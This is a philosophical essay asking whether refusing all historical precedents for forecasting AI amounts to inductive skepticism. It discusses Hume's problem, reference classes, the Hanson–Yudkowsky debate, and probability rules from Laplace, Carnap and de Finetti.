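# Whether rejecting all precedents about AI collapses into inductive skepticism

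## What it means to reject every precedent about AI

People often predict what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do by comparing it with the printing press, electricity, the Industrial Revolution or the atomic bomb, and expecting it to follow a similar course. A precedent is a past case, or a class of past cases, offered in this way as evidence about AI. Some writers answer that AI is so unlike anything before it that no precedent can show what it will do. Others reply that every prediction about the world assumes the future will resemble the past in some way, so someone who rejects every precedent can predict nothing about AI, and perhaps nothing about anything. If they are right, rejecting all precedents about AI leads to inductive skepticism, the view that no inference from observed cases to unobserved ones is justified.

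Much of the wider debate about AI already relies on history. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent disputes over AI's future are more about how technology changes over time than about the technology itself. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction and later expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. By contrast, *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) concludes from the history of writing, printing, industrialization and the internet that "no true singularities exist", since each of these upheavals eventually became governable. When the past supports such different forecasts, rejecting every precedent can look attractive.

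### Induction, analogy and reference classes

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, where the conclusion could be false even if the premises are true. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example of inferring that because bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, the next similar piece will probably nourish them too. The next loaf could still be poisonous. Anyone who draws the inference assumes that the next loaf is like the earlier ones in whatever makes bread nourishing, and not only in colour and crust. A resemblance assumption, in this sense, is an assumption that a predicted case is like observed cases in some respect that matters to the prediction.

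Applying a precedent to AI means inferring from past cases to a less familiar one. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives an example. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations had similar fears about the printing press, the telephone and the internet. According to the paper, writing extended memory and printing spread knowledge. The record of mistaken alarms is therefore some evidence against the present alarm that AI will erode human knowledge, though the paper grants that this one could prove correct.

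An analogy has a narrower base. It uses known similarities between two particular things or domains to support a further similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes how, in 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine in search of drugs against spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. Schaumann guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Arguments of the same form can be very weak. Thomas Reid observed in 1785 that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis and that several have moons, and he thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they also have inhabitants. These similarities were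 real, but they were much less relevant to his conclusion than a drug's chemical structure is to its effects on the body.

A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequencies a forecaster uses to estimate a new case. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of car insurers, who estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the record of similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city. Insurers can narrow the set by age or type of car. But every driver belongs to many such sets, and different sets yield different risks. This difficulty is still called the problem of the reference class, the name the philosopher Hans Reichenbach used in a 1949 passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes.

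Psychologists call using a reference class "taking the outside view", which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the workings of the case itself. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman illustrates both with a textbook on judgment and decision making that he and a team set out to write for Israeli high schools in the 1970s. After about a year of work, everyone privately estimated how long the rest would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. About 40 percent had never finished, and the others had needed between seven and ten years. The team took eight. Kahneman calls it a fluke that the match was so close, and bases his case for the outside view on more general grounds.

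*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) reports that decision makers have a strong tendency to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. People do this even when the problem is writing a textbook. This tendency is one reason some forecasters are wary of the claim that AI is without precedent.

### From bad analogies to no analogies

Critics of AI precedents often complain that people mistake analogies for arguments. Speakers on AI risk have compared AI to an octopus, an engineered virus and a chimpanzee that people raise from infancy. The chimpanzee may be charming when young and still maul its keeper as an adult. This example shows that a kindly raised creature could turn dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that AI probably will. A golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy, would suggest the reverse, so the conclusion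 depends on the choice of animal rather than on evidence. These critics usually accept analogies as illustrations. In place of analogical arguments, they want a detailed account of how AI systems work and how developers train them, or at least a search through all the relevant cases, not just the ones that suit the speaker.

*AI is (not) the new* (2026) makes a related criticism of "gestalt analogies", broad comparisons that convey the historical size of a change without identifying the technical and social properties the comparison depends on. Policymakers who rely on them may apply an old solution to a technology that works quite differently. The paper recommends using more exact analogies instead.

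In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said that he would mostly "decline to reason by analogy" about AI that repeatedly improves its own design. He preferred causal reasoning, which works out what a process will do from the mechanisms that drive it, though he expected only "weak, vague predictions" from it. He argued that the start of self-improving AI is neither the start of life nor the invention of agriculture, and that a similarity with so many differences shows very little. He accepted the outside view for students' homework, where the new case differs from the old ones no more than the old ones differ from one another.

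### Reference class tennis

An exchange he called "reference class tennis" had provoked him. Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, describes this game as people on opposing sides insisting or denying that an example belongs in the reference class. There were three candidate classes for self-improving AI.

A contributor to the forum LessWrong classed belief in the Singularity, meaning a runaway process of AI self-improvement, with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. By the contributor's count, such beliefs had come true 0 percent of the time, and the contributor concluded that one should dismiss this one too.

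The economist Robin Hanson chose a different reference class. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) counted perhaps four occasions when a new and faster mode of growth appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In the figures Yudkowsky cites from him, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. Hanson inferred that another jump was perhaps overdue, that the transition would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month. He also thought that each jump had given early adopters less of an advantage than the one before, so he expected only moderate inequality from the next one, "nothing like a basement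 AI taking over the world".

Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a reference class for AI, he would pick great changes in the process that produces complex designs. That class had two earlier members, the divide between nonlife and life and the divide between evolution's designs and human ones. He concluded that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will end up looking "pathetically overconservative".

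So the three records pointed to different outcomes for the same event: no transformation, very fast growth with moderately unequal gains, and a rupture on the scale of the origin of life. Yudkowsky thought that the outcome wouldn't vindicate anyone's method either. If a single AI raced ahead of everything else, people would say afterwards that the event had been like the origin of life and unlike agriculture, and they would say the opposite if the whole economy accelerated. Hanson objected in the comments below the post that he had offered many arguments besides this projection. The two went on to dispute which abstractions deserve trust in such forecasts.

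Later work has quantified the spread. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked for a starting probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, will cause human extinction by 2070. Different ways of interpreting and combining the reference classes gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff takes these figures as a non-speculative case for concern. A critic of precedents could point out that the highest is more than 1,600 times the lowest, and question how much the exercise has narrowed the range of plausible answers. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are similarly sensitive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2021 model that starts from the history of attempts to develop transformative technologies. Its central estimates range from the 2030s to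 the middle of the century, depending above all on what counts as one attempt and how fast the inputs to AI research grow.

### Three positions

Someone who complains about precedents may hold any of three positions, and they differ greatly in strength.

The mildest is to reject particular precedents, for stated reasons, while keeping others. This is selective rejection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) finds the comparisons with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press inadequate because they leave out the danger to national security, and prefers a comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of articles that compare AI with nuclear technology, lists the differences that limit the comparison: software is intangible, AI has progressed at unprecedented speed, and private industry dominates it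 whereas states controlled nuclear technology early on. Both sides of that disagreement still expect to learn from history. Even sweeping language can hide a selective view. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) tells its readers that AI is making their base rates for careers and start-ups as obsolete as travel times from the age of horses. It then turns for guidance to the people who lived through the invention of writing, the Industrial Revolution and the rise of computers. (The horses are a precedent too.)

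A stronger position rejects every historical case proposed so far. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to it on one question, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They write that "there is no reference class, as it is an event like no other". They consider animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, and argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. But they call this uniqueness a matter of degree and accept that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can provide qualitative insight. When Yudkowsky declined to reason by analogy, he rejected all the proposed parallels and continued to make predictions by reasoning about mechanisms. Someone who holds this position can still accept a better precedent later. Meanwhile, they can use observations that are not historical parallels, such as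 how present AI systems behave in tests.

The third and far more radical position is that AI resembles nothing observed in any respect relevant to predicting it. This excludes not only steam engines and atom bombs but also earlier AI systems, other computer programs, and other machines that need power and break down. Outright defenders of this position are hard to find. Even the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, whom Fisher and Severini quote as saying in 1983 that the process leading to the Singularity "cannot yet be predicted", relied on past experience. He was confident that the Singularity would come, and the grounds he gave a decade later included the constant acceleration of technology and the human desire for competitive advantage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls even a weaker claim, that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology, "difficult to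 sustain", because automated planning, adaptive control, learning from feedback and software replication all have substantial histories.

Wholesale rejection of precedents about AI can mean either rejecting every precedent proposed so far or denying that any past case is relevantly similar to AI.

### The collapse argument

Armstrong explains how to estimate a project's length from other projects with similar features, then remarks that the outside view looks to him "a lot like… induction". If he is right, a person who rejects every outside view of AI may be rejecting induction as well as a forecasting technique. The argument that rejecting every outside view collapses into inductive skepticism builds on this possibility in five steps.

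1. Every prediction needs a resemblance assumption.
2. Wholesale rejection denies every such assumption about AI.
3. So a person who rejects all precedents can predict nothing about AI. (This is the local conclusion.)
4. The ground for the rejection is novelty, and novelty is a feature of every future case.
5. So that person can predict nothing at all. (This is the global conclusion.)

Step 1 applies to all predictions, including modest ones. An engineer who expects next year's AI models to run on electricity assumes that next year's chips will work like this year's. Step 2 is about what the person who rejects precedents believes, and it takes wholesale rejection in the radical sense of denying all relevant resemblance. Together, the two steps imply the local conclusion, which rules out any forecast that AI will be catastrophic or harmless, and any estimate of how likely either is.

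Step 4 introduces the reason for the rejection. Suppose the reason is that nothing like advanced AI has existed before. Tomorrow's loaf of bread has not existed before either. If novelty alone stops past cases from counting as evidence, then past loaves are no evidence about tomorrow's, and to be consistent the person must give up every resemblance assumption, not only those about AI. By step 1, no predictions remain. But writers who stress AI's novelty often have a more specific reason in mind. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* says that a claim of discontinuity must rest on a particular difference that is independent of novelty. The difference it names is that AI agents offer a substitute for inference itself, whereas earlier tools only stored or transmitted the results.

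The local conclusion is a problem for anyone who rejects all precedents about AI but still predicts that it will end the world or enrich it. Someone content to forecast nothing about AI can accept that conclusion. The global conclusion is aimed at that person, who presumably still relies on past experience in other matters, such as expecting food to be nourishing.

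## Hume's argument and the assumption behind every prediction

The first step of the collapse argument, that every prediction needs a resemblance assumption, goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued for it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and more briefly in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume thought that every inference from experience relied on a single assumption, which nobody could give a reason for believing. If he was right that there is only one, someone who denies it to reject precedents about AI can no longer expect bread to be nourishing either. So it matters whether all predictions need the same assumption or different predictions need different ones.

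### Hume's dilemma

Hume starts by claiming that no object, considered by itself, reveals what it will cause. Millican explains in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction* that Hume thinks we can always imagine a different effect without contradiction, so only experience can tell us that flames are hot. Likewise, the colour and texture of a loaf do not show that it will feed anyone. People expect it to because similar loaves have fed them before.

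Hume then asks what reasoning takes a person from "all the bread of this appearance that I have eaten was nourishing" to "the next piece will be nourishing". The premise covers only bread already eaten, so something has to connect it to a conclusion about bread that nobody has tried. Hume says that if reason makes the connection, it must rely on the uniformity principle, which holds that "instances, of which we have had no experience, must resemble those" that we have experienced, and that nature always keeps to the same course. This principle covers everything unobserved, so it is far broader than the assumption that one loaf will resemble earlier ones.

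Hume allows two kinds of argument for such a principle. The first, demonstration, works from the relations between ideas, as mathematics does, and nobody can deny its conclusion without contradiction. But anyone can imagine a loaf that looks like all the others and poisons the person who eats it. Nature could change its course without contradiction, so no demonstration can prove that it won't.

Henderson points out that this leaves open the possibility of demonstrating that the next loaf will *probably* nourish, which is all that most people want. The best-known attempts use probability theory, and they need a starting assignment of probabilities before any evidence comes in. Most philosophers have given up trying to prove that one starting assignment is the correct one.

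The other kind of argument appeals to experience, on the grounds that the uniformity principle has worked so far. Every day, for example, bread has nourished people as it did the day before. But to treat this record as evidence about tomorrow, a person must already assume that tomorrow will resemble the past, which Hume describes as "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question". Lipton recalls in *Waiting for Hume* that this part of Hume's argument hit him particularly hard, because induction's track record had seemed to him the only good reason to trust it.

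Some philosophers accept this circularity. They say that the argument from the track record uses an inductive rule without including it among the premises, and that this is harmless for someone who already trusts the rule. However, a perverse rule can support itself in the same way, as Henderson also describes. Someone might always expect that whatever has mostly happened so far will mostly not happen in future. Their predictions have mostly been wrong, so by their own rule they should infer that their predictions will mostly be right from now on.

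Lange (2011), in *Hume and the Problem of Induction*, says that on the standard interpretation Hume denies us any degree of confidence in a prediction. On this interpretation, we have no right to be 90 percent or 70 percent confident that the sun will rise tomorrow, or even to think it more likely to rise than not. Lipton contrasts this with an older, weaker observation that the evidence for an inductive conclusion never guarantees it, and he rebukes students who mistake that observation for Hume's conclusion. People can live with the weaker observation because probability is enough for making choices. Someone who dismisses precedents because AI *might* turn out differently has made only this weaker observation, which also applies to bread and doesn't stop people from eating it.

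### Resemblance in which respects?

The uniformity principle is also hard to interpret, because the future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. Henderson gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. That record gives them no reason to expect to be under 40 on their next birthday, though they do have reason to expect it to fall on the same date.

The principle is false if it means that unobserved cases resemble observed ones in every respect, since things change as they age. If it means only that they resemble them in some respect, it is surely true but doesn't help anyone predict anything. A useful version would have to lie between the two, and Miller (1995), in *How little uniformity need an inductive inference presuppose?*, notes how difficult it is to formulate one that is "not uninterestingly false". Nelson Goodman made the problem harder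 with "grue", an invented colour word that fits every green emerald seen so far and yet leads to the prediction that later ones will be blue.

Because the principle is so vague, it cannot settle disputes over AI precedents. The LessWrong contributor who put the Singularity among failed prophecies thought that the future would resemble the past. So did Robin Hanson, who expected a new mode of economic growth because there had been several before. Both could accept the uniformity of nature without changing their views. They disagreed about which features of the past would carry over, and Hume's principle does not specify those features.

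### One assumption or many

In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume had made a logical error, and Samir Okasha later developed the argument. As Henderson presents it, Hume was entitled to say that every inductive inference presupposes something about the world, but he then reasoned as if they all presupposed the same thing. Logicians call this mistake a quantifier shift because it reverses the order of "every" and "some".

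Let *i* stand for an inductive inference, *p* for a claim about the world, and P(*i*, *p*) for "*i* presupposes *p*". The modest claim is:

∀*i* ∃*p* P(*i*, *p*): for every inference, there is some claim that it presupposes.

Hume's argument needs:

∃*p* ∀*i* P(*i*, *p*): there is some claim that every inference presupposes.

The modest claim does not entail the one Hume needs. Everyone has a mother, but it does not follow that somebody is everyone's mother. Similarly, suppose people made only two inductive inferences. One, about tomorrow's loaf, presupposes that bakers will keep to their usual ingredients. The other, about next year's computer chips, presupposes that silicon will keep its electrical properties. Each inference has a presupposition, but they have none in common.

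A defender of Hume could try to construct a presupposition that all inductive inferences share. If an inference presupposes whatever follows from its own presupposition, then two inferences with different presuppositions both presuppose that at least one of those presuppositions is true. Extended to all inferences, this becomes the claim that some unobserved things resemble observed ones in some respect. That preserves Hume's principle only in a version too weak to support a prediction. A person who rejects every precedent about AI can accept this version, because they can say that bread will keep resembling past bread but that AI is a different case.

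Alexander Jackson weakens the presupposition further in *How to Solve Hume's Problem of Induction* (2017). He argues that reasoning from evidence E to a conclusion H presupposes at most that if E is true, then H is. He finds it implausible that inductive reasoning presupposes that the future will resemble the past. For the loaf, the presupposition is at most "if bread like this has always nourished people, this piece will too", which isn't about steam engines or AI.

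Part of the collapse argument survives Sober's diagnosis. Its first step requires only that each prediction have some assumption behind it, which is compatible with that diagnosis. The local conclusion also stands, whether predictions about AI rest on one assumption or many.

But rejecting precedents about AI no longer leads directly to doubt about every prediction. If a single principle supported all predictions, a person who gave it up for AI would also lose their grounds for expecting bread to nourish them. With many separate presuppositions, they can drop some and keep the rest, and their doubt extends only to other predictions that depend on the ones they dropped. It may well extend some way beyond AI. A person who doubts that silicon will keep its electrical properties in next year's AI data centers has the same reason to doubt that a new phone will work, but they can still expect bread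 to nourish them.

The collapse argument does not use this short cut. Its fourth step starts from the reason for rejecting precedents. If that reason is only that AI is new, it also applies to tomorrow's loaf of bread, whether or not predictions rest on a uniformity principle. Sober's diagnosis therefore protects only people who have a narrower reason for rejecting precedents.

### Attempts to restore the general doubt

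Several philosophers think that Hume's problem remains even without his uniformity principle. Lipton finds it curious how little the argument depends on the details of our inductive practices: "all that counts is that they are not ...". His modern version of the dilemma has no premise about what each inference presupposes. To justify induction, we need some reason to think it reliable, and that reason must be either deductive or inductive. We cannot deduce that induction will be reliable from premises that do not themselves rest on induction, and an inductive reason would be circular.

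Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, explains how Okasha's side can answer Hume before criticizing that answer. Any general rule of induction works in some possible worlds and fails in others, including worlds whose history up to now is identical to ours. Anyone who follows such a rule therefore seems to need a reason to think that it works in our world. If people do not follow general rules when they reason from experience, they do not make this assumption, and Hume's demand for a reason does not apply. "Induction" would then refer to many separate inferences rather than a method that needs justification.

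This answer may only postpone the problem. If the inference about the loaf depends on a claim about bakers, that claim is also a belief about the unobserved, so it needs its own inductive inference, which has its own presupposition, and so on. This replaces Hume's circle with a regress, which Sober thought still led to skepticism. Okasha is less worried and writes, "Perhaps infinite regresses are less bad than vicious circles after all". John Norton, who holds that particular facts justify particular inductions, thinks the regress may end harmlessly.

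Kelly gives what seems to me the most worked-out case for the pessimists.

Kelly considers the moment just before anyone acquired their first piece of inductive knowledge, when people knew only what they had observed, what they could deduce from it, and what they could know without experience. If every induction requires prior knowledge of a presupposition linking observed cases to unobserved ones, they would have needed to know one already. But such a presupposition seems to be something people learn by induction, so no one could have gained that first piece of knowledge. Kelly admits that such a moment may be philosophical make-believe, but replies that anyone who accepts the requirement is committed to there having been one. He also thinks that inductive skepticism is false and that its refutation must come from elsewhere.

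If Lipton, Sober and Kelly are right, the skepticism they restore threatens someone who accepts every precedent from the printing press onward just as much as someone who accepts none, because it does not arise from anything a person has said about AI. The collapse argument was meant to show that rejecting precedents creates a special problem, but this problem already applies to everyone.

### Is AI a theoretically poor subject?

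Marc Lange's 2002 objection to Okasha bears more directly on AI. When people know a lot about a subject, specific background beliefs can replace the uniformity principle. Lange doubts that Okasha has shown we are entitled to those beliefs, and he points to settings where scientists have hardly any. Kelly quotes his remark that scientists have often worked in contexts that were "remarkably theoretically barren" and were still justified in extending the patterns they observed to new cases. Lange's examples come from astronomy and from macroecology, the study of large-scale ecological patterns. With so little theory available, the inference seems to depend on something like a general presumption of uniformity.

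In the abstract of his 2003 reply to Lange, available on PhilArchive, Okasha defends his view using Bayesian models of learning, in which a person assigns probabilities to a range of possibilities and revises them as evidence arrives. Okasha says Lange overlooks the fact that this range comes from outside the model. Henderson is not convinced that this frees induction from general rules, because every Bayesian revises probabilities by the same rule. With AI, the range of possibilities is itself in dispute. Hanson and Yudkowsky, for example, disagreed partly about which outcomes deserved serious consideration.

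Whether AI is theoretically poor depends on what one wants to predict about it. Physics and engineering explain a great deal about how chips behave, how much power they draw and how they fail, and computer science explains a great deal about what programs can do and how people can copy them. There is no comparable theory of how a system much more capable than its makers would behave, or how an economy full of such systems would grow. Hanson's projection from a handful of growth modes and Henry Adams's law of acceleration both belong to the area that lacks such a theory.

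Peden (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction at the Frontiers of Science*, offers a way to reason in such places without a uniformity principle. It relies on the fact that most large samples from a finite population resemble that population. For instance, whatever the share of white balls in a huge urn, more than nine in ten of the possible samples of 2,500 balls will have a share within two percentage points of the urn's. Peden argues that, under certain conditions, this lets us extrapolate from a large sample even when we have no theory of the subject.

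Precedents about AI do not fit this remedy well. Hanson had perhaps four growth transitions, and Yudkowsky's preferred class had two members. Tests of existing AI systems supply far more cases, but the way those cases were sampled is a problem. Henderson notes that defenders of this style of argument do not apply it when we have reason to think the sampling favours some members of the population over others. Only existing AI systems have been tested, so a forecaster who wants to know about much more capable ones has a sample from the less capable end of the range.

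If Lange is right, the collapse argument regains some force in the poorly understood parts of the subject. A person who refuses to extend any pattern without a theory behind it would have to reject the astronomers' inferences too, along with the trust people placed in bread for thousands of years before anyone understood digestion. But a general presumption of uniformity is most plausible where we know of no relevant difference between the old cases and the new one. Someone who can name such a difference in the case of AI may set the presumption aside there and still apply it to the stars.

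### What Hume's problem can settle about AI

Hume's dilemma applies to every inference from the observed to the unobserved. Lipton says that it leaves us no reason to prefer science to reading animal entrails as a method of prediction. It therefore gives us no reason to prefer the Industrial Revolution to the origin of life as a guide to AI, or to reject both. A critic who cites Hume against historical parallels must also give up forecasts based on laboratory tests. A defender might reply that the critic still expects bread to be nourishing. That reply may expose an inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the Industrial Revolution is evidence about AI.

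Millican argues that Hume wholeheartedly endorsed induction as the only legitimate way to reach conclusions about what we have not observed, while denying that it has any independent rational warrant. Hume recommended modesty, and more of it for some subjects than for others. He asked how we can be satisfied with our views on the origin of worlds if we cannot give a satisfactory reason for believing, after a thousand trials, that a stone will fall. One could put advanced AI nearer to the origin of worlds than to falling stones, but that would be a judgment about how far AI lies from ordinary experience, since the dilemma applies equally to both.

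An argument about induction can still count against one side in particular. In *Induction and the Glue of the World*, Bhogal discusses philosophers who follow Hume in denying that anything holds the world's events together. When opponents accuse them of inviting inductive skepticism, they usually answer that "everyone has a problem with induction". Bhogal replies that their view of the world creates a further problem that their opponents do not share. For the collapse argument to succeed, people who reject all precedents about AI must similarly be relying on a reason that, applied consistently, would also rule out predictions they want to keep. The mere fact that AI is new is such a reason, but a specific difference between AI and earlier tools may not be.

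## What probability theory says when past cases count for nothing

We can use probability theory to calculate what a forecaster loses by treating past cases as irrelevant. We can also use it to distinguish the claim that earlier technologies don't resemble AI from the claim that nothing observed resembles anything unobserved. The simplest setting is a series of trials that each end in success or failure. For example, a trial might be the arrival of a new technology, which counts as a success if the technology did no lasting harm.

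### When every sequence is equally likely

Suppose someone refuses to favour any course of events over another, and so gives every possible sequence of successes and failures the same probability. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven trials, two begin with ten successes, one ending in an eleventh success and the other in a failure. Since these two are equally probable, the chance of success after ten successes is still 1/2, as it was before the first trial, and it would still be 1/2 after a million successes in a row.

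The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected this assignment in 1950. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) quotes his remark that adopting it means deciding never to let experience change one's expectations.

Treating all sequences of successes and failures as equally likely implies a strong opinion about the long run. Most sequences of 1,000 trials contain close to 500 successes, so anyone who weights them equally must be more than 99.8 percent sure that the success rate will be between 45 and 55 percent. Someone who adopts this attitude to AI on the grounds that nobody can know anything about it is therefore still making a specific claim about the success rate.

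The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reached a different answer, which follows from giving equal probability to each possible *number* of successes. In three trials there can be zero, one, two or three, so each total gets 1/4. The only sequence with three successes gets the whole 1/4, and the three sequences with two successes get 1/12 each. After two successes, the chance of a third is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* derives the general result, known as Laplace's rule of succession, that after *m* successes in *m* trials the chance of another is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2), which is 11/12 after ten successes.

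Laplace counted 1,826,213 sunrises in 5,000 years of history and put the odds on another at 1,826,214 to 1. But his rule gives much less support to long runs. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, calculates that on the same evidence the chance of the sun rising every day for another 4,000 years is only 56 percent. After ten successes, the rule gives a 92 percent chance that the next trial will succeed, but only about a 52 percent chance that the next ten all will. This matters for sweeping claims from history, such as "no true singularities exist." If we count the four upheavals behind that claim as successes, the chance of another success is about 83 percent, but the chance of ten more in a row is only about 33 percent.

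### A scale from learning to not learning

Carnap later placed both answers within a single family of rules. For two outcomes that are equally likely at the start, the chance of success on the next trial is

(successes + *k*) / (trials + 2*k*),

where *k* is a positive number that the forecaster chooses. It works like an imaginary record. A forecaster who chooses *k* = 10 predicts as if they had already seen ten successes and ten failures before the first real trial. Zabell notes that the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had found the same kind of rule before Carnap did.

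| *k* | Chance of success after 10 successes in 10 trials | Unbroken successes needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Laplace's rule) | 0.92 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 8,000 |
| *k* → ∞ | 0.5 exactly | no number is enough |

At the other end of the scale, a forecaster with *k* = 0 who sees the first trial succeed is certain that the second will too. Carnap thought this unacceptable for small samples.

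Forecasters ignore precedent completely only at the limit of this scale, and at any finite *k* they learn something from past cases. A person who rejects precedents about AI could therefore defend themselves by using *k* = 1,000 for everything. Four past technologies would move their forecast only from 0.5 to 0.501, so in practice they would be ignoring history. A million nourishing loaves would still make them 99.9 percent confident that the next loaf will nourish. They could dismiss the precedents for AI and still trust bread without claiming that AI is special, because there are far fewer precedents than loaves.

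But few people could live by that rule. Someone who used it would be hardly more confident in a new lift after ten safe rides than before the first. If they trust the lift after ten rides but still give no weight to ten past technologies, the difference must come from something they believe about technologies, and they should explain what it is.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Computer scientists have their own version of the measure that prevents learning. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared the errors that programs trained on examples make on cases outside their training data. His no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learning algorithm has the same expected error on unseen cases, averaged over all possible ways the world could be with equal weight on each. When there are two possible answers, that error is 1/2, the same as guessing.

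Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with a person who predicts each morning whether their oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories, and 128 possible rules for predicting each day from the days before. Every rule gets all three days right in one history, one day wrong in three histories, two days wrong in another three, and all three days wrong in the last. A rule that expects more of the same therefore does as well, averaged over the eight histories, as one that always expects a change.

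Carnap's forecaster could not learn because it gave every history equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote critics who say that this weighting defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible", so it is unsurprising that all methods of learning are equally useless there. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses the uniform weighting as a mathematical tool and does not advocate it. He adds that evidence that the real world is non-uniform would not by itself support any particular method, because a non-uniform world might favour a rival method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must first justify assigning probabilities to possible worlds at all. This seems right, since a person can use a method without having a view about how often each kind of problem occurs.

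A weaker theorem needs no weighting at all. For any procedure that goes from data alone to predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another procedure does well. Every such procedure therefore has a bias towards some situations over others. (*The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) extends the debate to methods that choose among predictors by their past success.)

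The weaker theorem supports the first step of the collapse argument, that every prediction needs a resemblance assumption, but it doesn't show which assumption to make about AI. A critic who uses the stronger theorem against historical precedents must assume a world where nobody can learn from anything, including laboratory tests.

### Between the same kind and unrelated

To learn from past trials, a forecaster has to regard them as trials of the same sort. Statisticians express this as exchangeability, which means that the probability the forecaster assigns to a series of outcomes does not depend on their order. Two successes followed by a failure, for example, must be as probable as a failure followed by two successes. Henderson calls exchangeability a natural formal version of Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future.

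The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless sequence exchangeable must assign probabilities as if a coin of unknown bias were producing the outcomes. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, gives the formula. If *n* trials contain *h* successes, the probability of that particular sequence is

∫₀¹ *pʰ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(*p*),

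where *p* is the bias and μ describes how the person spreads their belief over its possible values. Laplace's rule follows when they spread it evenly from 0 to 1. A larger *k* in Carnap's rule concentrates it around 1/2, and the forecaster who never learns has put all of it at exactly 1/2. They treat the trials as the same kind of thing, but are already certain that the coin is fair, so ten heads in a row cannot change their mind.

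Exchangeability doesn't guarantee learning. In a finite sequence, it can even lead someone to expect the opposite of what they have seen. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) gives the example of a randomly ordered list of distinct items, such as a shuffled pack of cards. Every order is equally likely, but anyone who has drawn the ace of spades knows that the next card will be a different one.

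Philosophers disagree about whether we are ever obliged to judge trials exchangeable. In his early work, Carnap held that reason requires this judgment of people who have no information about the trials' order. De Finetti saw it as a personal judgment that depends on what someone knows. Huttegger explains that, on de Finetti's view, a person is inconsistent only if they use a learning rule while denying the assumption behind it. So someone who denies that AI and the steam engine are exchangeable makes no logical mistake unless they also apply Laplace's rule to both.

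They also don't have to say that the two are unrelated. De Finetti described an intermediate case, partial exchangeability, for outcomes that come in different types, such as Huttegger's examples of tosses of two different coins and medical trials with men and women. The order of outcomes makes no difference within a type, but outcomes of different types are not interchangeable. Outcomes of one type can still be evidence about another if someone thinks the types' underlying chances are related.

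In a made-up example, coin A stands for earlier technologies and coin B for AI. A forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the coins have the same bias and a 50 percent chance that their biases are unrelated, and initially considers every possible bias equally likely. Coin A then lands heads ten times in a row. The chance of heads on B is now 11/12 if the biases are the same and 1/2 if they are unrelated, so the forecaster's overall estimate is the average, about 0.71. The ten heads raise the estimate for B above 1/2, but by less than if the forecaster had been certain that the biases were the same.

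Now suppose that B lands tails ten times in a row. The two records are about 32,000 times more likely if the coins' biases are unrelated than if the coins share a bias, so the forecaster almost completely abandons the idea that the coins are alike. Their estimate for heads on B falls to about 1/12, almost exactly what it would have been if they had never seen coin A. Huttegger notes that in de Finetti's model the influence of one type on another does not last long. A weak precedent can therefore be useful at the start without doing much harm later.

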